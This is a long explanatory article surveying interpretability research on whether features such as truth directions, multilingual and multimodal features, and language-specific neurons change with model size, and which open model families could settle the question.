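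In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found less difference between model sizes. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and compared how the choice of dataset affected each model's errors on six tests. Models with 57 million parameters generally responded much like those with 760 million, but the smallest models diverged on two question-answering tests. In a separate experiment with image classifiers, the most influential training images also largely overlapped across sizes.

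These results don't directly contradict those of Grosse and colleagues. Two models can both improve when Wikipedia replaces another dataset, even if one learns from matching words and the other from matching themes. The largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained was also smaller than the smallest one in the influence study, so the shift towards themes may only begin in models larger than theirs.

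### One addition feature in several settings

Influence functions identify training texts rather than features. Anthropic's researchers found a more direct example of an abstract representation while tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One feature is active when the model adds numbers that end in 6 and 9, in both plain sums and journal citations, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

It is also active in a table of astronomical measurements. The earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. The table, the citations and the plain sums have almost no wording in common, but all three require the same arithmetic step.

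The model can also use the result of an addition without stating it. In the expression `(4 + 5) * 3`, features for adding 4 and 5 promote "9" as an answer, but they also feed into the multiplication that leads to 27. All of this evidence comes from one model, so it can't show whether such features are more general in larger models.

### A direction for truth

A concept of truth would have to be even more abstract, because true statements can be about anything. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in the three sizes of Llama-2. They gave the models simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". For each statement, they recorded the residual stream vector at the closing punctuation mark, then plotted these vectors along the directions in which they varied most.

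The plots for statements comparing two numbers changed with model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion version, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". A direction for "the first number is larger" would produce this pattern, since a larger first number makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. In the 70-billion version, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both comparisons.

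However, these plots show only what varies most. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on both kinds of comparison and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes were right more than 95% of the time in both the 13- and the 70-billion-parameter models. So the middle-sized model also had a direction that worked across topics, although it wasn't visible in the plot because other differences were larger.

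To test whether such a direction affects the output, they built a steering vector as Schut and colleagues did, from the difference between the average states for true and false statements. They added it to the model's state for false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement as true with the same confidence as a true one, or the reverse.

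| Statements used to find the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Locations of cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text without factual claims | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

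The larger model did clearly better when the direction came from both kinds of number comparison, but the smaller one did as well or better with directions based on cities. The interventions therefore provide weaker evidence than the plots that larger models represent truth more generally.

The last row suggests that plausibility explains some of the effect, because a direction based only on likely and unlikely text also changed many labels. For the statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95. But plausibility can't explain everything. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverged in this way.

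Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements don't let them distinguish truth from common belief, and that other model families may differ. Depth could also explain part of the trend. Within the 13-billion-parameter model, statements about cities and negated versions of those statements separated in opposite directions in early layers but in the same direction in later ones. A deeper model may get further through this process because it has more layers.

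Training time may also matter. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model memorised facts within a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a line, which helped it predict what came next. A very small model can therefore form a truth direction if it trains for long enough on suitable data. The larger Llama-2 models may have progressed further than the smaller ones through a similar sequence on the same text.

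## Features shared between text and images

A photograph of a bridge has no tokens in common with the bridge's name, whereas a sentence and its translation can share a name or a number. Researchers call a feature multimodal if it is active on both the photograph and the name. A modality is a type of input, such as text, images or sound.

Discussions of features shared between text and images often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. There is substantial evidence of an increase with model size only for convergence, the claim about separately trained models.

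| Claim | What researchers test | Evidence of growth with size |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features: a model that takes text and images has features active for both | whether the same feature or component responds to a thing and to its name | none, because the studies cover single models or a few unrelated ones |
| Mapping: a simple function can connect a vision model's representations to those of a text-only model | whether the text model can use the converted images, or whether the two arrangements match | little, mainly from colour words |
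| Convergence: models trained separately on text and on images become more alike as they improve | whether both models treat the same items as similar | yes, but only for coarse similarity |

### Features active on a picture and a word

OpenAI's CLIP, announced in January 2021, learns to match images with captions, using one network for images and another for text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons in the image network that respond to one subject in several forms. Neuron 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". By contrast, a face neuron in the older image network InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

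This comparison is based on a 2005 study of the human brain. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a neuron in the hippocampus that fired for pictures of the actor Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. The parallel with CLIP is limited because the word "spider" was shown to neuron 244 as an image. The neuron therefore links different kinds of image, and the test did not involve CLIP's text network. CLIP is also trained directly to match pictures with their captions.

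Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, allows a more direct test because it processes text and images in the same layers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of this model. They used only text for training, yet some of the features were also active on images. The best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, is active on the bridge's English name, on discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it, according to Anthropic's summary.

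To check how specific the feature is, the researchers sampled text that activated it at different strengths and had Claude 3 Opus rate how closely each passage related to the Golden Gate Bridge. The passages that activated it most strongly were almost always about the bridge. To test the feature's effect, they held it at ten times its highest normal strength, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. That experiment used a text prompt, so the evidence from images covers only when the feature is active, not how it affects the model's output.

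*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly. It points out that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A weak response to a photograph would therefore be little evidence that the feature represents the bridge in both text and images.

Because the dictionary was trained only on text, it could not have learned to merge pictures with words, so the overlap must come from how Sonnet represents them. However, such a dictionary will mostly miss features that respond only to images. It can therefore show that multimodal features exist, but not what share of Sonnet's features they make up.

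The study doesn't compare model sizes either. "Scaling" in its title refers to applying the method to a large model, and the researchers varied the size of the dictionary. Anthropic contrasts the depth and abstraction of Sonnet's features with the "rather superficial" ones in an earlier toy model, but that model processed only text, so it could not have had a feature for pictures.

### Counting multimodal features

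Estimating the share of multimodal features requires a dictionary trained on both text and images. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained such dictionaries on 1.2 million captioned images for layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of an open model, and had to balance the number of text and image tokens. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) studied LLaVA 1.5, another open model, and compared the top 1% of features for pictures of a class of objects with the top 1% for text about that class. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined, but the study describes this part of its work as preliminary and qualitative.

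A feature can be active on both text and images without meaning the same thing in each. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) found many features that were active on both. It summarized what each feature responds to in images and in text, and counted the feature as consistent only if the two summaries agreed to some degree. Adding constraints to the dictionary's training raised the share of consistent features in every layer, by up to 4.3%, without changing the model.

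The type of dictionary also affects how many features look multimodal. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) scored each feature in CLIP and three similar models from 0 (text only) to 1 (images only). A dictionary that picks its features one after another produced many more features near 0.5 than the other types.

One reason may be that a concept has a different direction in each modality. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) describes this possibility with two sums that share their strengths *z*ᵢ but not their directions:

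image vector = *z*₁**φ**₁ + *z*₂**φ**₂ + …

text vector = *z*₁**ψ**₁ + *z*₂**ψ**₂ + …

An ordinary dictionary entry has only one direction, so it cannot exactly rebuild both **φ**₁, the direction for "zebra" in images, and **ψ**₁, the direction for "zebra" in text. The dictionary may therefore learn two features for one concept. Bhatia and colleagues avoided the same problem between languages by giving each language its own decoder.

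### Where text and images meet inside a model

In most open vision-language models, an image encoder turns a picture into a few hundred vectors, an adapter converts these to the length the language model uses, and the language model processes them alongside the text tokens. In the language model's early layers, the image vectors look quite different from those of text tokens.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested whether a model uses the same components for both inputs. They wrote five tasks in two versions each. In one, the model counts bananas either in a picture or in a list of words, and the question is almost the same in both cases. For each version they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and MLP neurons that could do the task while the rest of the model received activations from a prompt with a different answer. They judged each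 such circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (contrast with the circuit − contrast without any components) / (contrast in the full model − contrast without any components)

The contrast is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and "without" means the activations come from the other prompt. The accepted circuit was the smallest with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, it contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

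Across Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B, the text and image circuits shared an average of only 18% of their components. The overlaps in the table are corrected for chance. The researchers then swapped one part of the text circuit with the same part of the image circuit.

| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or the list of words | close to 0 | no better than using random components |
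| The question | 12% | little loss |
| The last position, where the model answers | 38% | little loss |

Different components can therefore do the same job. The components that handle the question for text also work for pictures, so by that stage the picture's information must be in a form they can use. Counting shared components alone would not have shown this.

Gemma 3 and Qwen2-VL both had largely separate circuits for text and images, even though Google trained the language part of Gemma 3 on images from the start. Qwen2-VL's language part began as a text-only model.

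Nikankin and colleagues also measured how similar image tokens were to the tokens of matching text. The similarity rose gradually with depth and became high only in later layers, after the model had moved most of the information to other positions. They therefore copied the image tokens' states from later layers into earlier ones and continued the computation from there. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. Because they searched for the best pair of layers, some of this gain could have come from extra processing or from luck. But the same procedure helped less on text in about 79% of cases, which suggests that having image tokens in a text-like form earlier did help.

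In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where individual features begin to combine text and images. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and drew attribution graphs for prompts with images. Features that combined what something looks like with what it means appeared only from about layer 20, and earlier features were mostly specific to either text or images. Features shared across languages seem to appear earlier, since Harrasse and colleagues found the most multilingual features in the middle layers of their models, but the models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

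Even in the later layers, some features responded more to appearance than to meaning. For example, the same features responded to sea otters, seals and beavers. When the model was given a picture of the sum 1 + 2, visual features for the numeral 3 became active even though no 3 was in the picture, so the model may do part of such a sum in visual form. A picture of Mars activated features for a space shuttle. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the features in later layers and the model's answer changed to match Earth.

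However, they ran these interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and judged the results by inspection. They also often found several near-identical visual features active at once. If the transcoders split visual concepts this way, the splitting could have hidden some earlier sharing.

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compared two separate models and reported a much higher figure for sharing. Of the 6,312 neurons that mattered for reasoning in either Qwen2.5-Math-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4,703 (74.5%) mattered in both. But the two models have the same language backbone, so much of the overlap may predate the training on images. The result shows that training on images leaves many of the neurons used for reasoning in place, but a model could still have separate circuits for reading a picture and reading a list.

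None of these studies applied one method to several sizes of the same vision-language model. Gemma 3 would suit such a test because its versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters all accept images as input.

### Mapping images into a text-only model

A model that has never processed an image can still represent things that have an appearance. The question is whether it arranges them in a similar way to a vision model. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, collect earlier evidence that it does. Merullo and colleagues had connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear function, which was enough for good results on captioning and on questions about images:

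**t** = **A** **v** + **b**

Here **v** is the vision model's vector, **t** is the language model's input vector, and training adjusts only the matrix **A** and the constant **b**. A linear function can rotate and stretch the vectors, but it can't make a distinction that the vision model lacks. If the language model can use **t**, the two models must already have organised some of the same information in compatible ways.

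The image and text representations need not match closely, though. The matrix that connects them converts 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so it has about 4.2 million entries that can be adjusted by training on pictures paired with text. Success shows that the language model can use the matrix's output, which may preserve only the broad content of the picture.

A stricter test requires the mapping between text and images to preserve all distances. Huh and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and colleagues in which word vectors for visible things map onto image vectors for the same things in this way. Huh and colleagues also ran their own test on colours. They counted how often two colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and took language models' vectors for 20 colour words in sentences such as "This color is" followed by the word. Both sources gave roughly the layout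 that people perceive, with orange between red and yellow, for example.

Abdou and colleagues, whose method they adapted, had found that this resemblance increased with language model size. Their evidence comes from a small set of colours, however, and compares text models with human perception, not with a vision model.

Some researchers have matched images with words without training on any image-word pairs, using only the distances among the images and among the words. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that these results come from restricted settings, such as image collections with 100 categories, and do not carry over to realistic data. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that success also depends on whether each set contains enough information to identify the match. If pictures of cats, dogs and horses formed three groups at equal distances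 from each other, and so did the words, the distances would not show which group belonged to which word, even if the two arrangements were identical.

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an internal state can be transferred between text models using only rotation and rescaling. They took one model's state at "France", rotated and rescaled it, and put it in place of another model's state at "Germany". The transfer counted as a success if the second model then gave Paris as the capital. Over 20 pairs of models, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when the state for "France" came from the receiving model itself. With control rotations, the success rate was at most 2.2%.

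Larger donor models did not transfer better. Transfers into Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 35% of the time from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 45% of the time from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. The experiment involved no images, so it shows that text models can be compatible with each other but not whether they are compatible with vision models.

### Whether separate models converge

Huh and colleagues propose that models trained on different data, including different modalities, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

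They tested it on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model the captions. For each item, they listed the ten items nearest to it in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. If *N*ᵢ(vision) and *N*ᵢ(text) are the two lists for item *i*, each of length *k*, then

score = average over *i* of |*N*ᵢ(vision) ∩ *N*ᵢ(text)| / *k*

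If the vision model's ten nearest neighbours for an image of a lighthouse and the language model's ten for its caption have two items in common, the score for the lighthouse is 0.2. The score depends only on these lists, so the two models can have vectors of different lengths. The researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with vision models, and better vision models also scored higher. Larger models in a family usually predict text better, so the trend partly reflects size, although Huh and colleagues plotted performance, not parameter count. The highest score was only 0.16, which is far above the chance level of about 0.01 but means that, on average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch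 is noise or a real difference.

#### Why models might converge

One of their explanations is also based on capacity, but it predicts the opposite of the capacity argument about languages. If a task has one best representation, a larger model is more likely to contain something close to it, so large models should end up alike. They add that a model with more tasks to solve has fewer ways to solve them all, and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions. The two capacity arguments can both be true, because this one is about resemblance between models and the one about languages is about sharing within a model.

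They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would follow mathematically. Each event appears as exactly one picture and one sentence. Some models learn to make the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* match how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ] + constant

If every event has one picture and one sentence, beaches and waves appear together as often in the pictures as in the sentences. A model trained on the pictures and one trained on the text would therefore learn the same similarities.

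Real pictures and sentences do not correspond exactly. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. They found that more detailed captions raised the alignment score, as one would expect if missing information limits it. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that Huh and colleagues' argument implies that the two models agree on the distances between items, but the score measures only whether they agree on which items are neighbours.

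Other critics dispute what the agreement would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different modalities align, but argues that events in the world are not a representation, so models cannot converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a state represents. For instance, a state that is active for horses and for cows seen in the dark may represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "horse or dark cow".

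### How far the trend depends on the measure

Gröger and colleagues applied their correction for chance to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It had a large effect on the similarity measure CKA because some models' vectors had eight times as many numbers as there were pictures. The correlation between CKA and language-model performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation between shared neighbours and performance stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise calls it unfortunate that the link with performance is limited to the neighbour measure.

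Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only locally, on which items are close together. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that their comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it links all 1,024 items into a single network with the smallest total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counts how many of the 1,023 links are the same in both models.

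This measure rose with model size too, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the neighbour score. The researchers then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the models:

weight = exp(−|log(length in one model / length in the other)| / τ)

A smaller τ requires closer agreement. The table shows how much of each score remained and the weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10%.

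| τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour score remaining | Spanning-tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as the rule becomes stricter. The rise with model size also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. Larger models thus agree more on which items belong together, but there is little sign that they agree more on how far apart the items are.

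#### More pictures to choose from

Both of these studies kept the original 1,024 pictures, which Koepke and colleagues argue are too few to test for fine agreement. A small collection may contain only one other picture of a car, which will then be the car's nearest neighbour in both models. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption that names the same make. The two models' neighbours then no longer match, although neither is wrong.

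In these tests, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Chance contributes at most 0.01 to the first figure, so it can't explain the drop. Pairs of models with the same kind of input, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

The trend with language-model performance also depended on the size of the collection. It vanished when the researchers compared ten neighbours in a collection of a million items. It returned when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection (10,000 items), about the same share as in the original test. This objection also applies to the spanning tree, because its links join the closest items available among the same 1,024.

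Two models that process the same text can agree more easily than a vision model and a language model, since a caption usually leaves out details of the image, such as pose. Koepke and colleagues tested whether these missing details explain the lower agreement by generating captions of up to 500 words for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Longer captions brought the vision and language models closer, but only up to 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between two vision models. The figure was 77–85% among photographs of a single kind of object, so some of the disagreement is about how different kinds of object relate to each other, although their account of a shared coarse structure might suggest that it is limited to fine detail within each kind.

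They also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend, using 55 models and the original 1,024 pictures. The trend partly continued when they measured the models' ability with tests of word prediction and common sense, but the score levelled off when they used tests of knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. In that second case, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores worse than the newer models' average would. They used four sizes of one vision model, DINOv2, and leave open whether the score would keep rising if vision and language models improved together.

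## What studies of small models miss

Most detailed work on features uses small models, so claims about large models often assume that a mechanism that does a job in a small model does the same job in a large one. This assumption fails if the large model relies on something that researchers didn't find in the small model. That can happen for three reasons, and each needs a different check.

| Why the study missed the feature | Example | Evidence that this was the reason |
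|---|---|---|
| It forms only in larger models | a concept too abstract for the small model to learn | a larger model trained on the same data has it |
| The training data gave the model no reason to form it | a feature for pictures of bridges, in a model trained only on text | a model of the same size trained on richer data has it |
| The method could not detect it | a feature shared by two languages, in a search for neurons that tell them apart | a better method finds it in the same small model |

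Only the first reason involves model size. Comparing a small English model with a large multilingual one mixes all three reasons.

A weak method is easy to mistake for a missing feature. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds a model's internal state **h** only approximately, as **ĥ**. Qian and Scherrer measure how much it captures:

fidelity = 1 − ‖**ĥ** − **h**‖ / ‖**h**‖

If the state has a length of 10 and the part that the autoencoder's features don't capture has a length of 3, the fidelity is 0.7. Switching features on or off can't change the uncaptured part, so an experiment on features can't rule out that the model uses it. This may be why a single direction could switch Gemma 3's output to English when no set of autoencoder features could.

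### The French and German neurons

The neurons for French and German in Pythia show how the inference can go wrong. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained classifiers that used from 256 neurons down to just one. If a classifier works with one neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature.

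The researchers found neurons specific to French text, code in the programming language Go, and US patent documents. The French neuron was active on most French text and rarely on anything else, apart from French names and similar words in other languages. Setting it to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

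Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a neuron that responds to German text in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They used European Parliament proceedings in German and English, so the neuron could not separate the two languages by topic. When they held the neuron at its average value for English text, the model's loss on German rose by more than 10%.

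The German neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens and switches on neurons in later layers that continue common German three-token sequences. Removing the neuron more than doubled the loss on 189 sequences chosen because they depended on it.

Gurnee and colleagues' results count against large models having a single switch for each language. Their larger model has about 524,000 neurons, 44 times as many as the smaller one's roughly 12,000, and removing one neuron had an effect 40 times smaller in the larger model. That is roughly what we would expect if the handling of French were spread over a fixed share of each model's neurons.

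Large models may still have language-specific neurons despite the small effect. In the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, removing the neurons most associated with Chinese made the model much worse at predicting Chinese text. A large model may have many such neurons, with no single one mattering much.

Neither study can show whether languages also share features, because both searched for neurons whose activity separates one language from others. A neuron that responds equally to "small", "petit" and "klein" would score no better than chance in that search, however important it was. This limitation applies to models of any size.

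The training data is a second problem, because Pythia learned mostly from English. It would therefore benefit less from connecting French and German concepts to English ones than a model trained on a balanced mixture would. Testing whether a 70-million-parameter model is also too small for shared features would require looking for them in a small model trained on several languages. Harrasse and colleagues did something close to this with a 178-million-parameter model and found features active across five languages.

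The German circuit may also depend on the model being small. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the switch reduces interference by stopping neurons for German word sequences from responding to unrelated text. If so, the switch might be less useful in a model with more neurons. They studied only one model size, so this remains untested.

### Other errors that small models invite

Researchers often name a feature after the words that activate it most, which can make it look tied to one language when it isn't. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to the phrase "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues looked at the 20 examples that activated it most in 10 billion tokens of training text, and 16 were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those examples would have concluded that the neuron responds specifically to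 a fragment of German.

The opposite mistake is to give a feature a general label that holds mainly in well-represented languages. Karne found that topic labels for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 often failed on Serbian, even though a manual check showed that most were accurate for the examples they were based on. Labels from two language models gave nearly the same results, so the problem was probably in the features rather than in one model's descriptions. Karne suggests basing labels on examples from several languages.

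The results also depend on what researchers search for. A search that contrasts German with English finds language-specific units, which can then look like how models normally handle language. *Qwen-Scope* searched for toxicity features and found some of the same features in several languages.

Testing only in English can hide a difference between model sizes. *Qwen-Scope* used a few toxicity features as a classifier that flags a text if any of them is active anywhere in it. With features chosen on English text, both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B scored above 0.90 on English, where 1 is perfect. The same features worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and particularly poorly in Amharic. The larger model did better and was more consistent across languages.

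An intervention can also work in every language but work better in some than in others. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) took directions for kinds of figurative language from one language and added them to a model's internal state while it wrote in another. The average success rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4%, with improvements in 23 of 24 combinations of model and output language. In many English, Spanish and German settings, a direction from another language worked at least as well as one from the same language. Directions from other languages always worked less well in Bengali, and usually worked less well in Chinese and Italian. Testing only English and German would have suggested that directions from different languages are interchangeable.

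Image input is the clearest case of missing data, because the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 accepts only text, while the three larger versions also accept images. A comparison of all four would find no features shared between text and images in the smallest. Such features would then seem to emerge with size, somewhere between 1 and 4 billion parameters, even though the smallest model lacks them because it never had image input.

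### What small models can establish

Studies of small models can show that a feature doesn't require a large model. Harrasse and colleagues' result, for example, shows that features active in five languages don't require billions of parameters. But failing to find a feature in one small model doesn't show that every model of that size lacks it.

Small models allow controlled training experiments that would be too expensive to run repeatedly on the largest models. Dufter and Schütze, for example, reversed the word order of one language. These experiments show what can cause sharing, but not how strong each cause is in a large model.

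Saved checkpoints show how a mechanism formed. In the smallest Pythia, Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that separated German from English well at some point in training. Most began to do so around the tenth checkpoint and stopped by the fifteenth, and most had no noticeable effect on predictions. A study of the tenth checkpoint alone would have greatly overestimated how much of the model was devoted to German.

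The most important neuron developed differently. It could identify German well by the thirteenth checkpoint, but removing it raised the loss by only 0.4% at the twentieth checkpoint and by more than 10% at the hundredth. The model had also learned to continue the German word sequences before it relied on the neuron to do so. Studying only the final model would not have shown that two mechanisms formed separately and gradually became connected.

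Some findings also hold across model sizes. Karne repeated the Serbian tests on Gemma 3 with 1 and 12 billion parameters. At all three sizes, changing the script affected the active features less than changing the wording or the language did. Topic features also failed more often on Cyrillic than on Latin-script Serbian, and the gap again grew with depth. For these findings, testing only the smallest model would have led to the right conclusion about the largest.

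Other findings carry over within a model family but not between families. In the maths experiment by Bogdanov and Huang, a small Qwen3 model was a better guide to a larger Qwen3 than a Llama or Gemma model of matching size.

#### Features change in different ways with size

Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of seven model sizes suggests why some findings from small models carry over to larger ones and others don't. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but this varied by feature. Features for parts of speech and compound words looked much the same at every size. Features for programming languages and for facts about people tended to become concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, and some had a dedicated neuron only in larger models.

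Other features may split into more specific ones, as in Cammarata's image networks. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting online. A search for a single "capital letters" neuron would then work better in the small model, although the large one distinguishes more kinds of capitalized text.

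Gurnee and colleagues explain the general pattern by supposing that models learn the most useful features first and that larger models go on to learn less useful ones. If so, a small model is a reliable guide to the features every model needs, but a poor guide to rare or specialised ones. Features for a language that makes up a tiny share of the training text may be specialised in a small model but basic in a large one.

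### A gap that mostly did not appear

Using an unstated concept in several kinds of reasoning might require a large model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the concepts visible through the Jacobian lens a "workspace", after a neuroscience theory in which many brain processes read from one shared store. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the unstated concept "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changes its answer from 8 to 6.

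They ran 50 such prompts on three models. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Haiku is the smallest model in the Claude line and Opus the largest, though Anthropic doesn't publish their parameter counts. If each prompt was one trial, the swap worked 27 times on Haiku and 35 times on each of the others, a difference small enough to arise by chance.

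A different test did show an effect of size. The researchers told each model to think about a concept, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. The researchers do not know how the workspace as a whole depends on size, and suggest that smaller models might have an equally rich workspace, a smaller or less reliable one, or none.

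In July 2026, an independent researcher tried the swap test on five much smaller models. The researcher used 90 questions with an unstated step and attempted a swap only where the model had answered correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers, out of 90 | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3, tuned on instructions | 0.6 billion | 8 | 3 of 8 |
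| Qwen3, tuned on instructions | 1.7 billion | 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3, before tuning | 1.7 billion | 37 | 18 of 37 |

Swaps worked in a Qwen3 model less than twice as large as GPT-2 medium, even though it answered fewer questions correctly, so size is unlikely to explain the zeros in GPT-2. Someone who had tested only GPT-2 might have concluded that models below a billion parameters have no workspace. GPT-2 and Qwen3 are six years apart and differ in training data, design and tokenizer, and two model families are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

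The method could also be the problem. In a separate test on the same two GPT-2 models, the Jacobian lens was worse than the simpler logit lens at recovering the model's next word in 33 of 34 layers. If the lens fits GPT-2 poorly, swaps along its directions would fail whether or not the model has a workspace. The lens still showed the unstated concept on 13 of the 22 questions that GPT-2 got right.

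The 49% success rate in the untuned 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 can't be compared directly with Haiku's 54%, because the questions and the data behind the lenses were different. The small model also got fewer than half of the questions right. Size may have more effect on how many questions a model can answer through an unstated step than on whether it uses a concept of this kind when it answers them.

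### Which open models could settle the question

The published models limit which of the three explanations researchers can test. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need a family of models that differ in size but were trained on the same data. To study sharing, they need that data to include several languages, and images if the question covers them. Saved checkpoints let researchers separate the effect of size from that of training progress, and ready-made feature dictionaries save a great deal of computing.

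The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3. *Qwen-Scope* provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models.

| Family | Parameters | Languages | Images | Checkpoints from training | Public training data | Ready-made dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | mostly English | no | many | yes | no set for all sizes |
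| BLOOM | six sizes, 560 million to 176 billion | many | no | some | partly | no set for all sizes |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | many | from 4 billion up | no | no | Gemma Scope 2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7, 8 and 30 billion, among others | many | no | no | no | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3.5 | 2, 9, 27 and 35 billion, among others | many | yes | no | no | *Qwen-Scope* |

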